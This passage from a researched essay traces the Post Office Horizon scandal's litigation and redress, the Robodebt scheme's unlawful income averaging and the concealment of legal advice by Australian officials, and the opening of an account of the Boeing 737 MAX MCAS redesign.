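Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, had been campaigning since about 2003, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026). Computer Weekly's first report, in May 2009, told the stories of seven subpostmasters, starting with Castleton's. By October 2011, about two years after the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance formed, 85 people were seeking legal support. The 150 mediation claims were followed by a group action with 555 claimants. These totals count people who had come forward, so they are probably a poor measure of how often Horizon failed in any given year. They do show that publicity led more people to complain. A subpostmaster who had thought the problem was theirs alone could read about someone else's shortfall and find a group to write to.

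MPs could also compare cases from different constituencies. James Arbuthnot, whose Hampshire constituents included Jo Hamilton, could do this with his colleagues, and he had access to ministers and Post Office executives. After leaving the Commons in 2015, he continued the campaign in the House of Lords.

The group action allowed a court to examine complaints from many branches together, which Havery had declined to do in Castleton's trial, where he treated other branches' complaints as a distraction. Under a Group Litigation Order, one judge manages many similar claims and tries the questions they share. The first trial, in late 2018, dealt with the contracts, and the second, in 2019, with Horizon.

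The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, writes that the Post Office's legal team talked in private of trying to "thin the herd" and discussed attrition as a strategy. Attrition could work even with a weak defence, because each extra hearing used up the claimants' money. The two sides settled for £52.25 million on 10 December 2019, after the judge had sent them his draft judgment on Horizon and six days before he published it. About £46 million went on the claimants' costs, leaving them a small part of the settlement.

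The settlement also released the Post Office from a very wide range of claims, known or unknown, including claims about intentional conduct. Castleton is now testing the limits of that release by suing the Post Office and Fujitsu for more than £2 million. He wants a court to declare that fraud lay behind the 2007 judgment. He also alleges that the Post Office had known since July 2013 that Jenkins had misled a court, and that it gave a false reason for not calling Jenkins as a witness in 2019. Both defendants contest the claim, and no court has ruled on these allegations. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned an order to try the effect of the settlement separately (New Law Journal, *Post Office victim wins appeal against £2m trial split*, 2026).

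### Convictions and redress

The High Court's findings in 2019 did not quash anyone's conviction, so people had to appeal. The courts quashed the first convictions in 2020, and GRIP counted 86 convictions quashed before Parliament stepped in. In January 2024 ITV broadcast the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. Much of the story had been public for years, but millions of people now knew it, and the government introduced a bill that March. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

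The Act quashed convictions as a class, so people did not have to appeal individually. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* puts the number at about 900, while other counts start at just over 700. The Act probably also cleared a few people who had taken money, but the alternative was to leave hundreds of people, some of them old or ill, waiting for separate hearings.

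Redress schemes have paid £1,731 million so far, but they still handled claims one by one, and many claimants again had to prove their own cases. Hyde describes former subpostmasters who had to produce evidence of losses from decades earlier, at first without legal advice on whether an offer was fair. Legal costs for the schemes had reached £98.8 million by the end of March 2025. Williams accepted that the Post Office's lawyers had been too legalistic and had too often failed to give claimants the benefit of the doubt, and he held the Post Office partly responsible because it was their client.

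In the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), ministers accepted most of Williams's recommendations. They agreed that offers should match the top of the range a civil court would award, and that people who had taken a fixed sum could ask for permission to appeal. They only "acknowledged" his proposal for a permanent public body to run redress schemes whenever a public organisation wrongs people.

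### Capture

Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, accounting software that ran on a PC. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent three pre-Horizon convictions to the Court of Appeal. Two rest on Capture and one on another system, the Automatic Payment Terminal. The Commission was reviewing about 30 more in May 2026.

The Post Office opposes all three appeals, although its chairman, Nigel Railton, told MPs in January 2026 that Parliament should overturn Capture convictions as it had Horizon ones. He has since explained that the Post Office must either concede an appeal or oppose it. In these cases, he wrote, it was unclear how far the prosecution had relied on Capture, and there seemed to be other evidence. Christopher Hodges, who chairs the board that advises the government on Horizon compensation, replied that this was neither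 balanced nor persuasive. He also called the Post Office's conflict of interest "blatant" in a letter quoted in Flinders's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*.

Railton's argument has some legal force, because the court must decide whether each conviction is safe on all the evidence. But the Post Office made similar judgments about Horizon defendants for years, and an independent commission has already reviewed these cases and reached the opposite conclusion. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into software used before Horizon. By then it had paid over £9 million in redress for Capture, through a scheme that closes to new applications on 31 March 2027.

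### The police investigation

By 30 November 2026 the police inquiry, Operation Olympos, was focusing on 15 suspects. Detectives had interviewed 12 of them under caution, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Nobody had been told when charges might follow. Earlier in the year Commander Stephen Clayman, who leads the inquiry, had said he would need 210 investigators to have the files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028. He had 135 and hoped for 200 by April.

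Clayman intends to set out a new timetable once the Inquiry publishes its final report, which it had not done by that date. The Inquiry has to send warning letters to the people and organisations it plans to criticise, so that they can respond before publication. It was still sending these in spring 2026, and in July Williams said he was "still some months away" from publishing.

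## Robodebt: income averaging and the legal advice left out of the Cabinet papers

Robodebt's main fault was in the plan itself, and officials described it accurately in emails before anyone had built the software, whereas the subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's error logs to prove that Horizon was faulty. After the Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, the agency quoted many of these emails at length in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which traces the plan almost day by day until a Cabinet committee approved it in March 2015.

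The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and the law behind it. Human Services came up with the scheme, but the proposal had to go to Cabinet in the social services budget, so Social Services officials had a chance to object.

### How averaging produced a debt

Once the computer had averaged a person's yearly income, it compared the result with what they had declared for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, Human Services asked for evidence that the declarations were correct. If the person did not provide any, the department recalculated their benefit using the average and demanded repayment of the difference.

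In a hypothetical case, a casual worker stays on her employer's books all year but works in only 13 fortnights. She earns A$1,600 in each, or A$20,800 in total. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, claims benefit and correctly declares zero. The computer divides A$20,800 by 26 and records earnings of A$800 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefit.

Her supposed debt depends on the income test, the rule that reduces a benefit as income rises. The real tests varied between benefits, but suppose for simplicity that the test ignores the first A$100 a fortnight and takes off 50 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$800 a fortnight would then cut her benefit by A$350, and over 13 fortnights she would appear to owe A$4,550, although she actually owes nothing.

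Averaging can also hide a real debt. Under the same simplified test, someone on benefit all year who earns A$200 in each of 13 fortnights and declares none of it has received A$650 too much. Their average is A$100 a fortnight, which the test ignores, so averaging shows no debt. Human Services' own analysis of past records found that averaging increased debts by about 13 per cent overall. Debts that were too low partly offset those that were too high in that figure, so the errors for individuals could be much larger.

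Planning documents show that officials meant to spread income over the period of employment the employer reported, which could be shorter than a year. This would help someone who held one job for six months, if the employer gave the right dates, but not a casual worker whose employment lasted all year.

### What the Act required and which checks disappeared

The Social Security Act's fortnightly rule was meant to give people support when they most needed it, which for casual workers means the fortnights without work. Annual income doesn't show what a person earned in any one fortnight. Andrew Whitecross, a branch manager at Social Services, explained that averaging could at most point to a possible discrepancy, and only for someone on benefit throughout the period the tax data covered. Officials would still need other evidence before they could say that the person had been overpaid.

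Human Services staff had previously looked for that evidence by contacting the person and the employer. They used averaging only as a last resort, for example when the employer had gone out of business. Whitecross's objection seems to apply to this older practice too, but staff had at least tried to find the real figures first.

In 2013–14 the tax data flagged about 260,000 people for checking, but staff could review only about 30,000 a year. Robodebt was meant to deal with 866,857 cases from the three years to mid-2013, which would have taken almost 29 years at that rate. It made the larger caseload possible by dropping the inquiry to the employer and the staff review of the evidence. Benefit recipients had to find their payslips instead, sometimes for work done about five years earlier.

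Human Services described this as cutting red tape. One official gave evidence that discussions with the department's lawyers had concluded that the existing review and appeal process dealt with the risk of inaccurate debts. That process would be a reasonable safeguard if most people who received a wrong debt understood the error and appealed, but Social Services' policy staff warned that the scheme could discourage people from appealing.

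### The advice of late 2014

Officials from Social Services and Human Services discussed the plan in October 2014. Two of the Social Services officials later testified that they had thought it laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear. They didn't tell Human Services this, and their department's reaction may have looked encouraging.

On 7 November David Mason, an acting director in the Social Services branch that handled means testing, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation". He couldn't see how the department would defend such debts in a tribunal or court, particularly as Human Services had the power to ask employers for the real figures. On 18 December a Social Services lawyer formally advised, in a single sentence, that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

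SBS reported that a former Social Services director told the Royal Commission the legal advice was "black and white". Mason's email fits this description better than the lawyer's "may not", which was more open to argument. But even the lawyer's wording was a good reason to get a firm answer before going further.

Social Services had intended to tell Human Services once the legal advice arrived, but by then the Christmas shutdown had apparently begun, and nobody passed the advice on. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* also reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Human Services heard about the November advice at the time. Meanwhile, Human Services had drafted a budget proposal and stated in its checklist that the legal risk had been assessed and that the plan needed no legislation. The Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that the department's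 lawyers had seen the proposal.

### The February minute

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014 and asked Human Services for ways to strengthen the welfare system against fraud and error. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for checking benefit payments, drafted the reply. In his draft of 9 January, he openly described an "income smoothing methodology", estimated that it would save A$1.2 billion, and said that the plan would require a change of policy.

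On 20 January Social Services said in written comments that neither current policy nor legislation supported the method. An official at Human Services drafted a rebuttal and asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One replied that she didn't think so. The next day a colleague wanted to ask the department's lawyers whether anything prevented them from using averaged income in this way. He told her to hold off, because "we are very safe based on the policy advice we have to date". The lawyers had already advised on the online process that month, but nobody had asked them about averaging.

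Whitecross raised his objections with Withnell by telephone on 22 January. He testified that Withnell did not dispute them. Withnell said instead that Human Services lacked the staff to collect the extra information, and that the savings would fall short if it excluded people with small discrepancies or people who had been on benefit for only part of the period. A few hours later Withnell sent his superior, the deputy secretary Malisa Golightly, a new description of the plan that no longer mentioned averaging or the need for legislation.

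Social Services insisted on a legal warning, and page 10 of the final minute of 12 February reported its view that the plan would need legislative change. But page 2 said that the department could do the work "under existing arrangements", though the proposed changes would strengthen it. The minute did not name averaging, the method that the warning was about, but the Royal Commission thought that its language implied averaging and that Morrison understood this. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposals and keep working on the legislative changes.

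### The Cabinet proposal of March 2015

According to Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, Golightly told her in late February that Morrison wanted to avoid legislation. Wilson replied that the way of calculating income could not change without legislation.

On 27 February Withnell told two Social Services officials that a revised plan would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had the draft Cabinet proposal altered. The old text described tax-office income "equally distributed over the duration of employment". The new text said the approach "will not change how income is assessed" or how the department calculated overpayments, and the checklist said no legislation was necessary. The proposal still covered 866,857 people, and its costings assumed the computer would average the income of anyone who did not reply.

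Some Social Services staff remained suspicious. On 4 March their lawyer advised that the wider package, which included Robodebt, clearly needed some legislation. The staff asked Human Services to say so in the proposal, but it did not. By 24 March, the staff's list of possible legislative changes no longer suggested that the income-matching plan needed legislation. The Human Services official who received the list took this as agreement. Wilson testified that the new wording convinced her that Human Services had accepted her department's objection.

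The proposal went to the Expenditure Review Committee, a Cabinet committee that decides on spending, on 25 March. It was one of 51 from the social services portfolio. The Prime Minister's department had asked officials to cut it to three pages, and ministers on the committee relied mainly on even shorter summaries. They approved it without being warned that it might need legislation.

The checklist gave a yes-or-no answer to a question on which the two departments had disagreed for months. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that such proposals say whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law office, had reviewed and agreed with any advice on the need for legislation. It also wanted checklists to show who had given the advice and which legal risks it covered. The Solicitor had assessed the Robodebt proposal in March 2015, but only to see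 whether the government had the constitutional power to spend the money. An official could easily mistake that assessment for general approval.

During the pilot that followed, 60 per cent of people did not reply to the first contact, according to a draft brief of July 2015. Staff calculated their debts from the tax data, so the "last resort" had become the usual method. Golightly decided not to send the brief to the head of the department. The Anti-Corruption Commission found no sign that Social Services received the pilot's draft final report, which made the use of averaging plain. In December the government announced an extension of the scheme, which it expected to save A$1.3 billion over three years.

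### The findings on Withnell and Morrison

The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred to it over Robodebt. It found that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services in 2015, and that Wilson did so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, media release, 11 March 2026).

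Withnell had told the Royal Commission that Human Services dropped averaging before the scheme began. He told the Anti-Corruption Commission instead that he had expected staff to use averaging only after a full manual investigation. The Anti-Corruption Commission rejected both accounts. Human Services could not have investigated 866,857 cases by hand, as Withnell knew. If his second account were true, the department would also have sent Cabinet a plan that nobody had worked out or costed.

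The Royal Commission had concluded that Withnell meant to mislead the Cabinet committee as well. The Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that he did, because he may have come to accept his colleagues' argument that the new method was just the old last resort on a larger scale and so needed no legislation. Withnell said that he had always thought automatic averaging unlawful, but the Anti-Corruption Commission doubted this, since he had apparently never told the colleagues who were designing the scheme. The two findings are compatible, because an official can hide a method he believes to be lawful from people he expects to object to it.

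The Commission thought Withnell was exhausted and gave up insisting on integrity "in favour of a quieter life". Several witnesses described Golightly as a bullying manager, and said few people dared give her bad news. The Commission thought it likely that she told Withnell to do something about Wilson's objection, but less likely that she told him to lie. It did not refer Withnell for prosecution, because his evidence to its investigation is inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence would leave reasonable doubt.

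The case against Morrison was that he had read the warning in February, understood that the plan involved averaging, and did nothing to make sure Cabinet knew. The Royal Commission also raised the possibility that he had dishonestly avoided an obvious question. The Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence for Golightly's claim that he wanted to avoid legislation, and accepted his denial. It thought the idea of avoiding legislation more likely came from a general belief among senior officials that the government was reluctant to put contested bills to the Senate. It also noted that ministers on the committee had to trust the papers officials gave them, and the March papers stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A minister could have taken this to mean that officials had solved the legal problem. Clearing Morrison of corruption leaves open whether he should have asked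 how they had solved it in five weeks.

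## Robodebt: why officials kept the scheme running until 2019

The 2015 Cabinet papers hid Robodebt's legal problem from ministers, but people inside and outside the two departments kept raising it. Journalists, tribunal members and a leading barrister had all done so by mid-2017, yet the scheme ran for more than two more years.

### Public criticism and a pause

During 2016 the minister heard mostly good news from managers at Human Services, who reported record numbers of reviews and large savings and left staff complaints and system problems out of their briefings. This account comes from *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from Holmes's report by the campaign group Self Employed Australia.

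In January 2017 a long-serving employee of Centrelink, the department's benefits agency, told a journalist that the system was producing wrong debts. The employee described five errors. For example, the system sometimes counted the same income twice, and staff could not check its results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, learned of the claims on 10 January and dictated a reply in less than 15 minutes that did not address the wrong debts. The department publicly called the claims incorrect while introducing a manual check, which Holmes took as tacit confirmation that some of them were true.

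Human Services also paused the online system that month. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, it used the pause to deal with problems people had met during the rollout, and officials worked on making it clearer that people could correct their earnings, which would help those who still had their payslips. But the department kept averaging the income of people who did not reply, so it was repairing bugs without changing the unlawful specification.

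Holmes also found that some people had died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them. Each death may have prompted a review of that person's case, but neither department then reviewed the scheme as a whole.

Some former ministers have claimed that the government stopped the scheme when it learned of the problems. In its response to Holmes's report, the Australian Government rejected this claim and counted 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards. Robodebt therefore pursued most of its targets after the public criticism. In 2017, Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse from Melbourne. She had already agreed to a payment plan, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

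### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry into the scheme in January 2017. Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary at Social Services who had objected to averaging in 2015, was due to lead the first meeting with his staff. The day before, a Sunday, officials from Human Services told her by phone that they used averaging as a "last resort". Wilson later testified that she was surprised because she had believed Human Services had accepted her department's objection.

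She had a colleague ask for legal advice on whether the department could lawfully average someone's income as a last resort, when the person had given no information about when they had earned it. Anne Pulford, a lawyer in the team that had warned against averaging in December 2014, replied on 24 January that it could. She added that she was advising "on a general basis", without knowing what information the department was using. The written question did not mention that averaging had become the usual method during the pilot.

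On 19 February Louise Macleod, of the Ombudsman's office, asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging, past or present. Pulford found the 2014 warning and said it fell within the request, and her manager agreed. Robert Hurman, a policy official, first argued that the Ombudsman wanted only advice on last-resort averaging, but then drafted a reply that included both the 2014 advice and the new advice. By the afternoon of 23 February the reply contained only the new advice, and Wilson approved it as "fine to go". A few days later Pulford wrote that she understood officials had decided "at Deputy Secretary level" to leave out the 2014 advice.

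The Ombudsman soon learned of the warning anyway. Human Services had already given his office the February 2015 minute to Scott Morrison, and on 24 February Macleod asked about the statement on page 10 that the plan would need legislation. Social Services sent both pieces of advice on 1 March and explained why it had changed its mind. In his first draft of the explanation, Hurman wrote that it was "unclear" whether his department had misunderstood the plan in 2014 or Human Services had later changed it. The final version stated as fact that Human Services had taken the concerns into account and adjusted the process, which Holmes found plainly false. Wilson approved the explanation after asking only for the word "smoothing" to be changed to "apportioning".

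Human Services commented on an outline of the Ombudsman's report. One official told colleagues they had a chance to "effectively co-write the report", because the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", especially the sections on accuracy and fairness. These officials were trying to remove the questions that most needed an answer, although departments often comment on drafts and the officials also thought the investigators had relied on mistaken press reports.

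The Ombudsman published his report on 10 April. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The qualification matters because, for someone who had not replied, that information was often an annual total. Human Services resumed the scheme. That October, officials cited the Ombudsman's finding to the department's new secretary as reassurance about the calculations.

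Deception explains only part of this outcome. By 1 March the Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice and the warning in the minute, and it could have sought its own legal opinion. According to a Human Services official who attended the first meeting, the Ombudsman's staff had said they were comfortable with the policy and would focus on how the department had carried it out. The office questioned the legality of averaging again in 2018. Human Services answered that it relied on the best available evidence and averaged only when people had not taken the opportunity to provide information.

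### PwC's final report

Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help with the scheme's operational problems. The contract called for a final report and a plan for carrying out its recommendations. Holmes concluded that in about June 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, told a PwC employee not to deliver the report, which was substantially complete. The department paid the rest of the fee anyway. Holmes believed Campbell wanted to keep the Ombudsman from learning that the scheme was unlawful.

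It is not obvious why Campbell would have told PwC that it need not finish its report, since the Ombudsman had published his own two months earlier. But he could still have followed it up, and a Senate committee was taking evidence on the scheme in May. The Anti-Corruption Commission later required PwC to hand over any record of such an instruction. PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded one. Campbell could have given the instruction orally, but the lack of a record left little to support a finding against her.

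### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

People could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, told Parliament that in a series of decisions from 2016 the tribunal had questioned the legal basis of averaging (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled on a debt of A$7,452. The department had gathered no evidence of its own, and argued that averaging was appropriate because the person had not kept payslips. Carney held that the department had to prove the debt, and that averaging could not establish that there was a debt or how large it was. At best, averaging raised enough doubt for the department to use its powers to ask employers for the real figures. He applied the Briginshaw standard,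 an Australian rule that serious allegations need stronger evidence.

A department lawyer reviewed the ruling on 24 March. He advised that it contained no legal error and involved no important principle of law or policy, so the department should accept it and not appeal. A later summary for Annette Musolino, the department's chief counsel, added that the tribunal's second tier "would not decide differently".

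Human Services did not appeal the ruling, which would have been reasonable if it thought the ruling correct. But it recalculated only the debt of the person who had won and went on averaging other people's income.

The tribunal's structure made its rulings against averaging easy to disregard. A tribunal decision does not bind the next tribunal as a higher court's judgment on the law binds lower courts. The first tier also did not publish its social security decisions, so another person with an averaged debt was unlikely to know that Carney's ruling existed. The person who had won had no reason to appeal, which left only the departments to do so. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the second tier by either department would have made the cases public. It could also have led to a court ruling on averaging that applied to everyone. Holmes wrote that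 Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

The few cases that reached the tribunal were also unrepresentative. Some people could not answer the department's letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. They were presumably the least likely to appeal, and the tribunal reviewed only debts that someone had appealed.

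Some staff at Human Services noticed the pattern. On 25 March, after a third ruling against a debt from the online system, an official warned that leaving the ruling unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box". A fourth ruling followed two days later. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal appeals, had not heard of Carney's ruling. She assumed this was because it came from the manual process and her team tracked only online cases. The department was therefore counting its losses in separate categories, although averaging was the issue in both.

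By 19 April Bundy's team had ten lost online cases to compile. Some may have been decided on new evidence, which would not discredit the method. In others the tribunal had rejected the averaging itself, and one member suggested that it did not comply with the Social Security Act. Bundy wrote to colleagues, including Musolino, that if the department was not appealing, "we are accepting the decision is correct", and proposed a meeting on how to manage such cases. Yet she told the Royal Commission that she had never read a key ruling of that year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

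### A lecture in July and a question from the new secretary

The hardest warning to miss came on 20 July 2017, when the barrister Peter Hanks QC gave the main lecture at a national conference on administrative law. Hanks argued that raising debts by averaging was inconsistent with the Act, criticised the Ombudsman for not asking whether the process was lawful, and suggested that someone test the process in the Federal Court. Nine Human Services officers had registered to attend, and Maris Stipnieks, one of the department's general counsel, emailed Musolino during the lecture.

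That evening Musolino summarised the lecture for the secretary's office, writing that none of the criticisms were new and that the media team was watching for coverage. Campbell wrote "Noted Thanks" on a printed copy. Musolino later testified that she gave no instruction to examine Hanks's argument because she relied on her legal staff to advise her if they thought it necessary. Stipnieks's team recorded that it was considering the issue, but he could not recall anything coming of it. Each official could assume that someone else was dealing with it.

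Renée Leon replaced Campbell as secretary in October 2017. She testified that her first briefings gave her no reason to doubt the scheme's legality. The question reached her in February 2018 because a man who had won a second ruling from Carney, and had already received his refund, had claimed compensation and said he would talk to the media. In March the department's lawyers drafted advice for Musolino to give Leon, which firmly concluded that averaging was defensible and reasonable.

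### The Solicitor-General's advice

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* instead attributes the scheme's end to a Federal Court finding in late 2019 that it was unlawful.

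Officials had received much the same legal argument from their own colleagues in 2014, and later from Carney and Hanks. They could treat the first as a problem with a draft proposal, the second as one person's appeal and the third as an academic opinion. An opinion from the government's own senior lawyer or a finding by a court was much harder to set aside.

The government later cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion and repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

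### How the Royal Commission explained the delay

Holmes put much of the blame on the savings. She found that decision-makers measured Robodebt's success by the number of reviews and the money saved, and asked how to carry out the scheme without asking whether they lawfully could. The amounts made this question harder to raise, because an official who questioned averaging in 2017 was also questioning money that the government had already counted. Leon's incoming brief put the earlier estimate for the department's compliance measures at about A$8 billion over the coming budget years, and noted that planned changes would affect the savings.

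She connected this with deference, describing the lengths to which public servants would go to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". She also found that someone had pressured the lawyer who wrote the January 2017 advice. In her own, milder evidence, Pulford said she vaguely remembered being asked to find a legal basis for last-resort averaging but could not recall the context.

Holmes thought that Musolino had kept quiet in 2017 because she knew that her superiors did not want to hear that averaging was unlawful. Holmes also thought that when Leon asked in 2018, Musolino feared that her earlier silence would be exposed, and so dishonestly overstated the case for averaging, partly by citing a legal principle that she knew did not exist.

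Junior staff had reasons to keep quiet too. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that some public servants said they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the service. QLS Proctor, a legal magazine, quotes Holmes describing the affair as "venality, incompetence and cowardice".

The evidence for what officials did is stronger than the evidence for why they did it. For example, emails show who removed the 2014 advice from a reply, but not always what that person believed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme acknowledged that it had so little direct evidence of events that it had to reconstruct them from emails, briefs and other documents. A reader can accept its account of the events and still doubt some of the motives it attributes to officials.

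### The narrower findings of 2026

The Anti-Corruption Commission faced this problem when it considered the officials whom Holmes had referred to it. In April 2024, it initially decided not to investigate. After complaints, the commission's inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals. The investigation that followed heard evidence in private from the six people referred and 33 other witnesses over 35 days. It applied the same principle about serious allegations that Carney had applied to averaged debts.

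The anti-corruption agency found that Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct by withholding information from the Ombudsman. Human Services had assured her department in 2015 that it would not use averaging, and in January 2017 she learned that it was doing so. Telling the Ombudsman would have revealed that her department had agreed to the scheme on the basis of a broken promise, and that she had failed to check on it for almost two years. She supported Human Services' position instead. The anti-corruption agency did not refer her to prosecutors, for the same reason it did not refer Withnell.

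Catherine Halbert, the manager who worked on the replies with Wilson, was much newer to the scheme. Her group took over responsibility for it about three weeks before Christmas 2016. She tried to find out why Social Services had dropped its objection in 2015. One colleague told her he could not remember, and another searched his emails and reported that Human Services had given an assurance that it would not change how it assessed income. When she read Hurman's draft explanation, she replied that it was the answer and "it is true". This suggests she believed a false account that others had given her. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

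It also cleared Musolino. She had received tribunal summaries, and the agency inferred that she had read and understood Carney's ruling. But her department's lawyers did not tell her that averaging was unlawful, and in 2018 they drafted advice defending it. Relying on them may have been poor judgment for a chief counsel who had heard the opposing argument several times, but it is not the same as knowingly giving false advice.

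Besides her allegation about the PwC report, Holmes alleged that Campbell had knowingly been involved in misleading the Cabinet committee in 2015 and had told officials in January 2017 to stop answering a request for legal advice. The Anti-Corruption Commission was satisfied that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct in any of the three matters.

These findings do not vindicate the officials' work, since the agency agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms and described serious maladministration. But the law limits corrupt conduct to acts such as dishonestly performing an official duty or breaching public trust. The agency also gave more weight to ignorance than Holmes had, attributing Withnell's conduct partly to his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of social security law and their failure to properly involve the department's lawyers. Officials who don't know the law can keep an unlawful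 scheme going without concealing anything, so better rules against lying would not stop them.

### Settlements, the sealed chapter and reform

Recipients had also sued the government in a class action, which it settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. In his decision of June 2021, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" and said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. Writing two years before Holmes published the emails, he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

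Holmes thought the evidence had changed. The Conversation's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along* quotes her view that elements of misfeasance in public office "appear to exist". An official commits this civil wrong by deliberately or recklessly abusing public power and causing harm. The change in evidence may help explain why the second settlement was more than four times the size of the first.

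The chapter naming the people Holmes had referred stayed sealed until March 2026 to avoid prejudicing any trial. She had also sent allegations to the federal police, a legal professional body, the public service commission and heads of departments. By the time the government released the chapter, all the resulting investigations had ended.

Ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek said in their *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government had accepted all 56 of Holmes's recommendations, at least in principle. The Royal Commission's list has 57. The last, which is unnumbered, would repeal the section of the freedom of information law that protects Cabinet documents. Holmes wanted the government to keep such documents confidential only where it could identify a public interest in doing so.

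The reforms have gone furthest in the areas where officials had misled others. In February 2026 the Prime Minister's department told the Anti-Corruption Commission that the government had carried out the recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals and on the Ombudsman. The recommendations on the Ombudsman include a legal duty on department heads to use their best endeavours to help his investigations.

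Holmes had asked for less new law on automated decisions. She recommended that the government "consider" creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and giving some body the power to audit them, so it could accept both ideas without passing a law. She was firmer that departments using automation should give people a clear way to have a decision reviewed, explain on their websites in plain language how the process works, and let independent experts see the rules and algorithms. The auditor she described would examine an automated system's technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use. She did not include whether the system's rules were lawful, the question officials had avoided for almost five years.

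## The Boeing 737 MAX: MCAS, its certification and the months between two crashes

The Australian government took more than four years to stop Robodebt. Boeing and the FAA moved much faster after a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. Within about six weeks the FAA had estimated how many more crashes to expect unless Boeing changed MCAS, and Boeing was working on a fix. But airlines kept flying the aircraft, and a second one crashed before the fix was ready.

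The fullest account comes from the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. They judged Boeing and the FAA harshly, but they quoted Boeing's emails and minutes, so readers can often assess the evidence for themselves.

### Why the aircraft needed MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It revised the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. This made certification easier, because under the FAA's Changed Product Rule a manufacturer that changes an approved design can sometimes work to older versions of the safety rules.

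Since 1982, new types of airliner have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps the crew decide which warning to deal with first. Boeing argued that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception under the rule. The committee's staff thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion on both flights that crashed.

In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. The specialists thought the rule worked well for separate changes, but not for the combined effects of many changes or for how pilots cope with them.

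One of those changes was to the engines, which were larger than the previous model's and sat in a different position. In some conditions they made the aircraft less stable, and its nose tended to pitch up. This can increase the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Boeing addressed this with MCAS, which could bring the nose down without any action by the pilot.

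Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, in which a pilot keeps tightening the turn. Airline pilots would rarely if ever do this with passengers aboard, so the original version of the software would seldom have activated.

### The 2016 redesign

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet the FAA's requirements on how it behaves near a stall. Aircraft fly slowly just after take-off, when the crew has little height in which to recover. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the change. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, said MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

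Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. It therefore could not detect when the sensors disagreed, and had no way to tell a dangerously high nose from a broken sensor.

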